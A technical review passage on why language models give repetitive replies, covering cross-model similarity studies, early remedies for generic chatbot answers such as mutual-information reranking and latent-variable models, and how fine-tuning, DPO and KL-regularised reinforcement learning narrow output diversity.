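Jiang and colleagues found that switching to another model often adds little variety. The average similarity between two models' replies to the same query was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

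The bottom of that range is no higher than the usual similarity between replies with different ideas, so the averages are weaker evidence of similarity between models than of repetition within a model. Jiang and colleagues also ran a more direct test. For each query, they pooled all 1,250 replies from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had produced them. If each model produced different ideas from the others, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight.

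At the opposite extreme, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote a reply, 50 replies picked at random would come from about 22 models. The figure of eight is hard to interpret either way, because the 50 most similar replies aren't a random draw, and nobody has calculated how many models to expect if all 25 were as varied as they should be. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but that isn't enough to show that the models are fairly distinct.

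Identical replies can be weaker evidence of low diversity than they seem, because people also give identical answers when one answer is much more obvious than the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of asking people to complete "as busy as a ...". The two models that wrote the same "Empower Your Journey" motto also belong to the same family, which makes the match less surprising.

Agreement between models is clearest in the time metaphors. Each of the 43 models wrote 50 replies, and 90.2% of all the replies mentioned a river, so at most four models could have avoided rivers altogether. For this request, switching models would usually produce another reply that mentions a river. The result might be quite different for a less clichéd topic.

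### Are people more varied?

Perhaps people would say "river" too. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a model trained on human writing might be reproducing how often people use it. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human replies to their queries. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies in a small pilot with three prompts, but left the results out because they suspected that most of the crowdworkers' answers came from language models.

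In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts. They took 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations and wrote the other 100, which include "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa". Each model generated ten replies per prompt at temperature 1.

They counted two replies as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names didn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human label 79% of the time. They then used it to sort each model's ten replies into groups.

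They also combined variety with quality in a score called utility. It assumes that a user reads the replies in order and has a probability p of asking for another after each one:

utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p^10) × Σ p^(i − 1) × u_i

Here u_i is the quality of the i-th reply, which another model scores from 1 to 10. A reply that repeats an earlier one gets 0. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8. The table shows some of their results.

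| Model | Different replies out of ten | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely above 2.24, which is what a model would get by giving the same perfect answer ten times. The smallest Llama model had the most variety, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's, so many of its replies must have been poor. The smallest Gemma model had both more variety and a higher utility than the larger ones. A user who wanted only one reply would still have done better with a larger model.

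As a human baseline, eight members of the research team each answered the 100 prompts they had written. All worked or studied at the same institution, so they were probably less varied than people in general. Their answers were still more varied than those of most of the models.

This compares a group of people with a single model. That is the right comparison for anyone worried that millions of users will get the same few ideas from one chatbot. It is less useful for judging whether a chatbot repeats itself more than a single writer would, because one person asked for a riddle ten times, with no memory of the earlier requests, might well tell the same one each time.

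Thennal and Hatzel (2026) found a similar result for stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, they compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum. Human raters and three automatic methods consistently judged the models' narratives to be more alike than the human ones. Thennal and Hatzel describe the leading models as converging on a generic average story. One such story may resemble what a person would write, but a collection of them lacks the range of a collection by many people.

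Length and format could explain some of these gaps, since chatbots tend to present their answers in similar ways. However, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tests much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure.

### Chatbots against a web search

A search engine is another useful comparison, because people used to get their information from web pages by many different writers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 language models with Google on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used 200 prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about" followed by the topic. This tests something broader than reply diversity, because the prompts vary too.

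Another model, Llama 3.1, split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims. A natural language inference model then grouped claims that entailed each other, and Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic. They did the same for the top 40 Google results on each topic.

A larger sample turns up more rare claims, and a varied source needs a larger sample before its rare claims appear. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples to the same estimated coverage, which is the chance that the next claim would match one they had already found. It is roughly:

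coverage ≈ 1 − (number of claims found only once ÷ total number of claims)

If 200 of 1,000 claims turn up only once, coverage is about 0.8. The Google samples often had lower coverage than any model's. The study left those samples untrimmed, so the comparison probably understates how varied the search results were.

Google's results were still more varied than any model's. Their effective number of claims averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure for that comparison is 15.7%.

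GPT-5 was far above the typical model. Wright and colleagues estimate that models working from memory average about 940 claims, less than a third of Google's figure. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant web pages to read before it answers, adds about 660 claims. For people who use chatbots to look things up, retrieval may matter more than the choice between two models. Across countries, the benefit was largest for topics with varied search results.

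Larger models were again less varied than smaller ones. Without retrieval, the estimates are about 1,130 claims for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so fall back on the same material. Another possible reason is that small models make more mistakes, since the method counts false claims as well as true ones. It also doesn't test whether a claim is a relevant answer to the prompt. NoveltyBench found that much of the smallest Llama model's extra variety was of little use, and the same could be true of some of the extra claims here.

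### Newer models and longer conversations

Wright and colleagues found that variety increased from one generation to the next in most of the model families they tested, with Qwen as the exception. The largest increases came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found no increase in variety in their 15 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean similarity between replies from the same model was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues reported for older models.

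These results can both be right. An essay about the Berlin Wall contains dozens of claims, and a newer model may be able to produce more of them and include different ones each time. A one-line metaphor has room for only one idea, so a model that can produce hundreds of metaphors can still repeat the river. Being able to say more about a topic needn't change a model's most likely answer. GPT-5.5, which kept answering "Valparaíso", is newer than GPT-5. The Copenhagen study also varied the prompt, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the same one.

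Most of this evidence is about the first reply to a single message. Jiang and colleagues used only single-message queries in English, between 15 and 200 characters long. Replies later in a conversation could be more alike or less. Earlier messages rule out some replies. For example, fewer suggestions fit once a couple have settled on a beach honeymoon with a tight budget. But earlier messages also give the chatbot more details to respond to, so it might ask about the budget in one run and the dates in another. A fair test would have to give people the same conversation and see how much their next replies varied.

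## Why did early conversation models keep answering "I don't know"?

The first chatbots built on neural networks gave the same few stock replies to very different messages. They used sequence-to-sequence models, a design from machine translation in which one network turns the message into numbers and a second, the decoder, uses them to write a reply word by word. In 2015, Li and colleagues trained one of these models on film subtitles. Four replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output.

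Repeating "I don't know" across conversations is a different problem from giving similar replies to the same message. But researchers linked both to the one-to-many property, meaning that one message can have many suitable replies, and several of the remedies they tried between 2015 and about 2022 aimed to produce many different replies to one message.

### Choosing the most probable reply

The model trained on subtitles used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply. For "What is your name?", the top result was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". Yet only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know".

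A fairly rare reply can still be the most probable one if the specific answers split the rest of the probability. Suppose four people in 100 answer a question with "I don't know" and the other 96 each give a different name. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would give "I don't know" a probability of 0.04 and each name 0.01, so a search for the most probable reply would always return "I don't know".

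Random sampling would return it only four times in 100. Li and colleagues knew of this option but wanted a better objective, "rather than cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". Their diagnosis was that maximising the probability of a reply given the message favours replies that fit every message. They proposed to maximise mutual information instead, which measures how much more likely a reply is after this message than in general:

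log [p(message, reply) ÷ (p(message) × p(reply))]

The joint probability p(message, reply) equals p(message) × p(reply | message), so p(message) cancels, leaving log p(reply | message) − log p(reply). A weight, λ, controls how heavily the score penalises common replies:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ × log p(reply)

The table compares "I don't know" with a specific answer that is less likely after this message but much rarer in general.

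| | "I don't know" | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the message | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability overall | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Score with λ = 0 | −3.9 | −5.3 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

With λ = 0, the score is the ordinary log-probability, and "I don't know" scores higher than the specific answer. The specific answer scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.3, because the message makes it 50 times as likely as usual and "I don't know" only twice as likely.

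Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the score. It replaces log p(reply) with log p(reply | message) + log p(message) − log p(message | reply). The term log p(message) is the same for every candidate reply, so it can go, which leaves:

score = (1 − λ) × log p(reply | message) + λ × log p(message | reply)

In this form, a reply is good if you could guess the message from it. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about age, but "I don't know" could follow almost any question.

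Both forms caused practical problems. The first penalises all common wording, including grammatical wording, and it sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. The second form can only score complete replies, so they generated a long list of candidates with a beam of 200 and re-ranked them using another model they had trained to predict messages from replies. They did not change how they trained the main model in either case.

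| Test data and method | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, ordinary beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter, penalty on common openings | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter, re-ranking | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Films, ordinary beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Films, penalty on common openings | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Films, re-ranking | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

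Re-ranking helped less on film dialogue, where most of the candidate replies were already dull. On 1,000 Twitter messages, human judges preferred the re-ranked replies to the ordinary ones by a small but statistically significant margin. The judges also preferred the re-ranked replies to those of an older translation-style system, even though that system's wording was more varied, with a distinct-1 about twice as high.

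Some of the new replies to film lines were clearly better. For example, the reply to "How much time do you have here?" changed from "I don't know" to "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." Other new replies were specific but hard to connect to the message, such as "I'm the only one in the world" in answer to "I'm losing my grip."

### Does mutual information increase diversity?

Li and colleagues called their method "diversity-promoting", but they aimed to produce a single good reply to each message. The method makes a chatbot less repetitive across conversations, but there is still no variety among its replies to the same message. If the top-scoring reply to a question is "Twenty-five", the chatbot will give that reply on every run.

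Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) objected in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that the method conflates variety with informativeness. Replies can vary without being informative, as with "I haven't the foggiest" and "I couldn't tell you", and a model can also give informative replies that hardly vary. They also criticised using mutual information only after training, when it can merely reorder the candidates a model already produces. Their system builds it into training and adds a second network that learns to tell human replies from generated ones. The reply model is trained to produce replies that this network mistakes for human ones, so it has to match the variety of human replies.

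Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) argued in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* that the re-ranking version of mutual information addresses relevance, because it scores how well the reply predicts the message. That seems right for a single reply. But to make replies more diverse, a method has to compare the replies to one message with each other, or at least introduce some randomness, and mutual information does neither.

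### Many replies to one message in the training data

A competing explanation is that the problem lies in the training data. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, argue that a model trained on many different replies to the same message learns a kind of average of them. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (2018) attributes to earlier researchers the related view that many messages contain too little information to determine a reply. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) suggests model over-confidence as another possible cause.

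The two main diagnoses lead to different predictions. If the fault lies in how the software chooses a reply, good replies should already be among the model's candidates, and rescoring them should be enough. If it lies in the data, removing the ambiguous examples should help without rescoring, and the same fault should appear in other tasks, such as translation, when their data become ambiguous.

Wei, Lu and colleagues tested the last prediction in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (2017). They trained an English-to-German translation model on 5.8 million sentence pairs, then retrained it after randomly shuffling the German sentences among some of the pairs. They measured the length of the output and the entropy of its words, which is lower when a model keeps using the same ones.

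| Model | Length, as a share of human text | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.3% | 7.92 |
| Translation, no pairs shuffled | 98.9% | 9.98 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0% | 4.46 |

Shuffling did make the translations shorter and more repetitive, as the data diagnosis predicts. But the effect was modest until every pair was random, when the English sentence gave no information about the German one. The best a model can do then is write sentences that are common in general. This case is closer to a message that gives too little information than to one with many good replies, since a random German sentence isn't a good translation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that translation data can't exactly reproduce the conditions of dialogue.

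Csaky and colleagues tested the prediction about removing ambiguous examples. For each message, they computed the entropy of its replies:

entropy = −Σ p(reply | message) × log₂ p(reply | message)

A message's entropy is calculated from how often each reply follows it in the training data. A message that appears four times with four different replies has an entropy of 2, and one that always gets the same reply has an entropy of 0. A reply's entropy is calculated the same way from the messages it answers, so "I don't know", which answers many different messages, scored high. Pairs with an entropy above 1 were then removed from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations with about 90,000 turns.

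Removing the most open-ended messages took out 5.6% of the pairs and didn't help, and all four BLEU scores fell slightly. Removing the most generic replies took out 7.0% of the pairs and improved every measure used except distinct-1. All four BLEU scores rose, with BLEU-1, which counts single-word matches, going from 0.142 to 0.161.

This result casts doubt on the diagnosis that motivated the experiment. If messages with many replies were the main cause, removing those messages should have worked at least as well. The benefit came from removing replies that fit many messages, the same ones that mutual information penalises. But a model that sees fewer generic replies will probably write fewer of them whatever the underlying cause, so the experiment doesn't establish that Li and colleagues were right either.

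The differences were also small, and no people rated the replies. Most of the measures kept improving long after the model began to memorise its training data, so Csaky and colleagues doubted what the measures showed. The gains were smaller on film dialogue and Twitter.

### Comparing "I don't know" with the real reply

Khayrallah and Sedoc looked for the cause in the model's own scores. For each message in the DailyDialog training data, they compared the length-adjusted scores for "I don't know" and for the reply the model had trained on. A model that has learned its training data well should nearly always score the real reply higher.

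| Model | "I don't know" scored higher |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 71.5% |
| Standard settings, entropy-filtered data | 62.1% |
| Tuned settings | 4.7% |
| Tuned settings, entropy-filtered data | 10.8% |

The tuned model came from a broad search over settings such as the learning rate, vocabulary size and the strength of techniques that limit overfitting. It used the same data and the same likelihood objective as the first model, yet the preference for "I don't know" almost disappeared. Neither the data nor the objective can explain this change, since both stayed the same. Much of what researchers blamed on them may have come from badly tuned models.

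The comparison makes tuning look more effective than it is, because it uses messages the model has already seen. Csaky and colleagues counted 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog, of which 60,000 had only one reply, so a better-fitted model could memorise most of the answers. The four models ranked the same on new messages, but the real reply scored higher in fewer cases.

Human ratings also improved much less than the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, tuning raised the interest of the replies from 2.6 to 2.7 and their coherence from 3.5 to 3.8. The tuned chatbot no longer favoured "I don't know", but its replies were still duller than human ones, which scored 4.0 for interest and 4.6 for coherence. Filtering and tuning together gave the chatbot's most interesting replies, at 3.3, but also its least coherent, at 3.1.

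### Drawing a hidden variable before writing

The methods so far try to find one better reply. Zhao and colleagues instead wanted a model that could give several, each corresponding to a different fact or intention that the conversation leaves out. They adapted a design called the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which writes a reply in two steps:

1. It draws a hidden variable, z, at random. This is a list of 200 numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose centre and spread depend on the conversation.
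2. The decoder writes the reply from the conversation and z, taking the most probable word each time.

The only random step is the first one, drawing the latent variable z, which can determine the reply's overall point before the decoder writes anything. Ordinary sampling makes a random choice at every word, so the first few words can limit what the rest of the reply says.

Nobody can label the training data with the right z, so training uses a second network that sees the real reply and infers a distribution for z from it. The model maximises:

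average of log p(reply | z, conversation) − KL(distribution with the reply, distribution without it)

The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the real reply. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Penalizing this divergence matters because the model won't have the real reply when it is in use.

Training on this objective tends to make the two distributions identical. The decoder can already predict each word quite well from the words before it, so it gains little from z at first, while any information in z incurs the penalty. When the distributions match, the penalty is zero, but z contains no information about the reply. The decoder then ignores z, and the model behaves like an ordinary one without it.

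Zhao and colleagues countered this by introducing the penalty gradually and adding a task in which the model had to predict the reply's words, in no particular order, from z and the conversation. In that task, the decoder could not use the previous word, which it usually relies on. In a separate test on newspaper text, the KL term was 0.05 with neither remedy, which means that z held almost no information, and 15.94 with both.

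The main experiment used transcripts of telephone conversations, with several acceptable replies gathered for each test message. Precision, a rough measure of relevance, was calculated by matching each generated reply to the most similar acceptable one and averaging the match scores. Recall was calculated by matching each acceptable reply to the most similar generated one, so a model scored higher if its replies covered many possibilities.

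| Model | BLEU-1 precision | BLEU-1 recall | Dialogue-act precision | Dialogue-act recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with sampling | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.736 | 0.514 |
| CVAE | 0.372 | 0.381 | 0.704 | 0.604 |
| CVAE trained with dialogue acts | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.721 | 0.598 |

The plain CVAE covered more of the acceptable replies, but its replies matched them less closely. Its precision fell most when few replies were suitable, for example when one speaker was telling a story and the other only needed to say "uh-huh". A dialogue act is what a reply does, such as answering yes or making a statement. Training the model to predict the dialogue act as well recovered the lost word overlap, but not all of the lost dialogue-act precision.

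### SpaceFusion

Gao, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Optimizing Diversity and Relevance in Neural Response Generation*, suggested why the hidden variable makes replies less relevant. Most draws from a Gaussian fall near its centre, so common and often generic replies end up there. More interesting replies lie farther out, but replies there are also rarer and more likely to be irrelevant.

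Their model, SpaceFusion, arranges replies so that direction corresponds to the idea and distance to relevance. One network turns the conversation into a point, which is the model's predicted reply. Another turns each real reply into a point in the same space, and a single decoder turns points into text. Besides the usual task of reproducing the real reply from either point, training has two extra terms:

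- The interpolation term picks a random point on the line between the conversation and a real reply, and trains the decoder to write that reply from it. Very different replies can't share a line, so they end up in different directions.
- The fusion term pulls each conversation towards its own reply, while pushing different conversations apart and different replies apart. Without it, conversations and replies form two separate clusters with a gap between them.

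To write several replies, the model starts from the point that represents the conversation and takes a step of fixed length in a random direction for each reply. For "Anyone want to start this game?", the starting point gives "I would love to play this game". A step towards refusal gives "I am not interested in the game", and a longer step towards a question gives "When is it?" Without the two extra terms, the path from the starting point to "Yes I do" passed through "I'm single :( though".

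The table shows results on Reddit conversations. Precision and recall are BLEU scores from 0 to 100, so every model's replies overlapped very little with human replies. People rated relevance and interest from 1 to 5.

| System | Precision | Recall | Relevance | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceFusion | 0.40 | 0.26 | 2.72 | 2.53 |
| CVAE | 0.16 | 0.18 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| Ordinary model with sampling | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
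| Human replies | – | – | 3.59 | 3.41 |

SpaceFusion came first among the models on every measure, but in the human ratings it beat ordinary sampling by only 0.14 for relevance and 0.10 for interest. The raters saw just one reply per conversation from each system, and Gao and colleagues treated interest as a stand-in for diversity. The only evidence that SpaceFusion's replies to the same message were more varied is therefore recall, which depends on word overlap. The human ratings and the automatic scores also conflicted on whether the CVAE was better than ordinary sampling.

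*Generating Dialogue Responses from a Semantic Latent Space* (2020) criticizes SpaceFusion for still training the decoder to reproduce the real reply word for word, an objective that treats every other good reply as an error. It proposes dropping this objective and matching messages to replies only by their positions in a shared space of meanings.

### One decoder for each kind of reply

The hidden variable can also be a simple choice among a few options. Du (2026), in *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation*, gives each option its own decoder. The work appeared in October 2026 but belongs with the older research, since it uses recurrent networks, the type common before today's large language models, and a set of conversations from 2018. The probability of a reply is a weighted sum over the decoders:

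p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(decoder | conversation) × p(reply | conversation, decoder)

Without guidance, training may improve only one decoder, because the one that learns fastest is used for more and more of the replies. The model can also learn to ignore the choice of decoder, as the CVAE ignores z. To address this, Du sorted the training replies into groups by their vocabulary, roughly one per topic, and used the groups as labels. One decoder then wrote mostly about food and another about education.

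With five decoders, the BLEU overlap between five replies to one message averaged 0.22, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary model. But the ordinary model's replies came from the top of a single ranked list, where near-duplicates are common, and Du didn't compare the mixture with random sampling. Four annotators preferred the mixture's replies to those of two other models more often than the reverse, but they too judged one reply at a time. Training took three to five times as long as for a model with one decoder, and the graphics card's memory could hold at most five decoders.

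### Which of these ideas suit large models?

Hidden variables were already going out of use by 2020, when *Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) described models of this kind as "now rarely used by practitioners". Optimus combined two pre-trained language models, BERT and GPT-2, with a hidden variable and SpaceFusion-style training. On DailyDialog, it had a precision of 0.313 and a recall of 0.362, against 0.222 and 0.265 for a CVAE. The CVAE was much smaller and had no pre-training, so the hidden variable may account for little of the difference. Optimus could also control only sentences of moderate length, according to the paper.

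The approach is less attractive for large models. The better a decoder predicts the next word from the previous ones, the less it gains from a hidden variable. A hidden variable also requires more training and an extra network, and separate decoders multiply the memory needed. Users of a large model can get part of the same effect by naming a topic or an attitude in the prompt.

Entropy filtering works with any type of model, but counting exact repeats suits short messages such as "How are you?" A message of 200 words almost never recurs word for word, so its entropy would be 0 however many good replies it had. A filter for today's data would have to group messages by meaning, which worked less well than exact matching when Csaky and colleagues tried it.

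The mutual-information score is easier to apply to large language models. Its first form needs no second model, only access to token probabilities, because the same model can score a reply with and without the message. But it wouldn't stop a chatbot from repeatedly naming Valparaíso when asked for a random city. The score penalizes replies that are likely after any message, such as "I don't know". Valparaíso is very likely after a request for a random city and very rare otherwise, so the score would rank it even higher.

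## Why does post-training narrow a model's replies?

Today's base models usually give varied replies to a single prompt, unlike the early conversation models. Most of that variety disappears when developers turn base models into assistants.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows when this happens, because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these copies in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

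### The loss at each stage

All 13 models have 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines that start from it.

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next came DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning.
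- Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mix.

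The 15 tasks included summarising, programming, maths, writing stories and answering questions on which people's values differ. Each model generated 16 replies to every prompt, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning and measured the semantic diversity of the final answers as the average cosine distance between them (1 minus cosine similarity). The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

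| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in fine-tuning, while a good part of Instruct's came in DPO. Instruct also regained some diversity during fine-tuning, which its row doesn't show. It started from a model with only 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on the broader data raised this to 62%. The earlier training had therefore made the missing ideas unlikely without erasing them.

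Fine-tuning left both the Instruct and Think lines less varied than the base model on all 15 tasks, but later stages sometimes added variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO added variety equal to 21% of the base model's level to the Instruct model's answers, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. Fine-tuning reduced Think's variety by amounts ranging from 45% on instructions with checkable requirements to 80% on one set of news summaries.

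The RL-Zero row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because most of these models had improved very little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Diversity also depended on the kind of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

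### Fewer ideas in more varied words

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. These scores understate the number of ideas because embeddings make replies on the same topic look alike, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores themselves.

The table compares the base model with the finished Think model on four tasks. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) measures variety of wording. The natural language inference (NLI) score here is 1 when replies are neutral towards each other on average, lower when they tend to entail each other, and higher when they tend to conflict.

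| Task | Vendi score | EAD | NLI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 6.9 → 2.6 | 0.23 → 0.80 | 1.16 → 1.12 |
| Questions about values | 4.6 → 1.6 | 0.24 → 0.74 | 1.09 → 1.04 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 5.2 → 1.6 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 1.09 → 0.89 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.1 → 1.3 | 0.45 → 0.32 | 1.08 → 0.70 |

For stories and questions about values, the wording became much more varied while the replies grew closer in meaning. Across all 15 tasks, average EAD rose from about 0.43 to 0.58. Some of this rise may not reflect differences between replies, because EAD also falls when a model repeats itself within one reply, as base models tend to do.

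The embeddings are probably a better guide than the NLI scores, which barely moved for the same two tasks. The NLI comparison matched sentences by position, so it compared, for example, the third sentence of one story with the third sentence of another. Most such pairs are unrelated, which keeps the score near 1 whether or not the stories share a plot. The stable scores could still mean that the replies made different claims and that the embeddings were partly detecting a shared tone or layout.

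GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated the finished Think and Instruct models' narrower stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### How much of the loss is wrong answers?

A model becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is not a problem. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt but about 95% at least once in 16 attempts, so it could already find most of the answers, and post-training mainly made it do so reliably.

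Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct replies only, to separate this effect from real narrowing. The table shows the results for the base model and the finished Instruct model on four tasks with checkable answers. IFEval gives instructions such as using a required format, and MBPP and HumanEval ask for short programs. The last column is the fall in diversity among correct replies divided by the fall among all replies.

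| Task | All replies | Correct replies only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Almost all of the loss on IFEval is real narrowing, while a bit more than a third of the loss on MBPP comes from removing wrong programs. The paper's text gives the real narrowing as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but in its results table, 38% is the share of the MBPP loss due to wrong answers.

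The HumanEval result is less certain. Only problems with at least two correct replies count toward the score, and the base model solved few of the problems, so its score comes from a small and probably easy subset.

Stories and questions about values have no correct answers to filter by, so this method can't divide up their losses.

### Larger models and other temperatures

Models much larger than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models show a similar pattern. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had versions of Tulu 3, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, continue poems. On a scale where 100 means no similarity, the base model's continuations scored 45.4 for semantic diversity. The score fell to 20.8 after fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. Fine-tuning removed 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 22%, much like the order of losses in Olmo's Instruct line.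 These results come from a single task.

The Olmo results also come from sampling at a low temperature. The settings used for the comparison reduced the base model's semantic diversity by 11% relative to its recommended temperature of 1, a small loss compared with those from post-training. Karouzos and colleagues tested this only on the base model, so the finished assistants might be noticeably more varied at temperature 1.

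### Maximising reward

One explanation for the narrowing follows from the goal that developers set. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model should earn a high average reward but stay close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. A penalty based on KL divergence keeps it close, and a number β sets the penalty's weight. If p(y) is the trained model's probability for reply y, ref(y) is the reference model's and R(y) is the reward, training maximises:

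Σ p(y) × R(y) − β × Σ p(y) × ln [p(y) ÷ ref(y)]

At the best possible solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. For that to hold, the quantity R(y) − β × ln [p(y) ÷ ref(y)] must be the same for every reply. Solving for p(y) gives:

p(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's:

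p(a) ÷ p(b) = [ref(a) ÷ ref(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to show how strongly the goal itself favours a few replies. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1.

| β | Reply with the higher reward | Reply with the lower reward |
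|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

For β = 0.05, the exponential is exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives the 88/12 split. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, and at that setting the better-rewarded reply is more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The formula gives the same result whether the gap of 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality or a quirk of the grader.

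The same arithmetic can turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in reward into the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b:

chance of preferring a = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)]))

If 55% of raters prefer a joke about cats and 45% prefer one about dogs, the reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. If β is 0.05 and the model was equally likely to tell either joke before training, the trained model would tell the cat joke about 98% of the time.

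#### When the rewards are equal

Rewards for maths and code are often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct answers then get the same reward, so the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose that model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3, another 0.1 and wrong answers 0.6 in total. With a small β, the probability of a wrong answer falls almost to zero and the correct solutions end at about 0.75 and 0.25, which is still a ratio of three to one.

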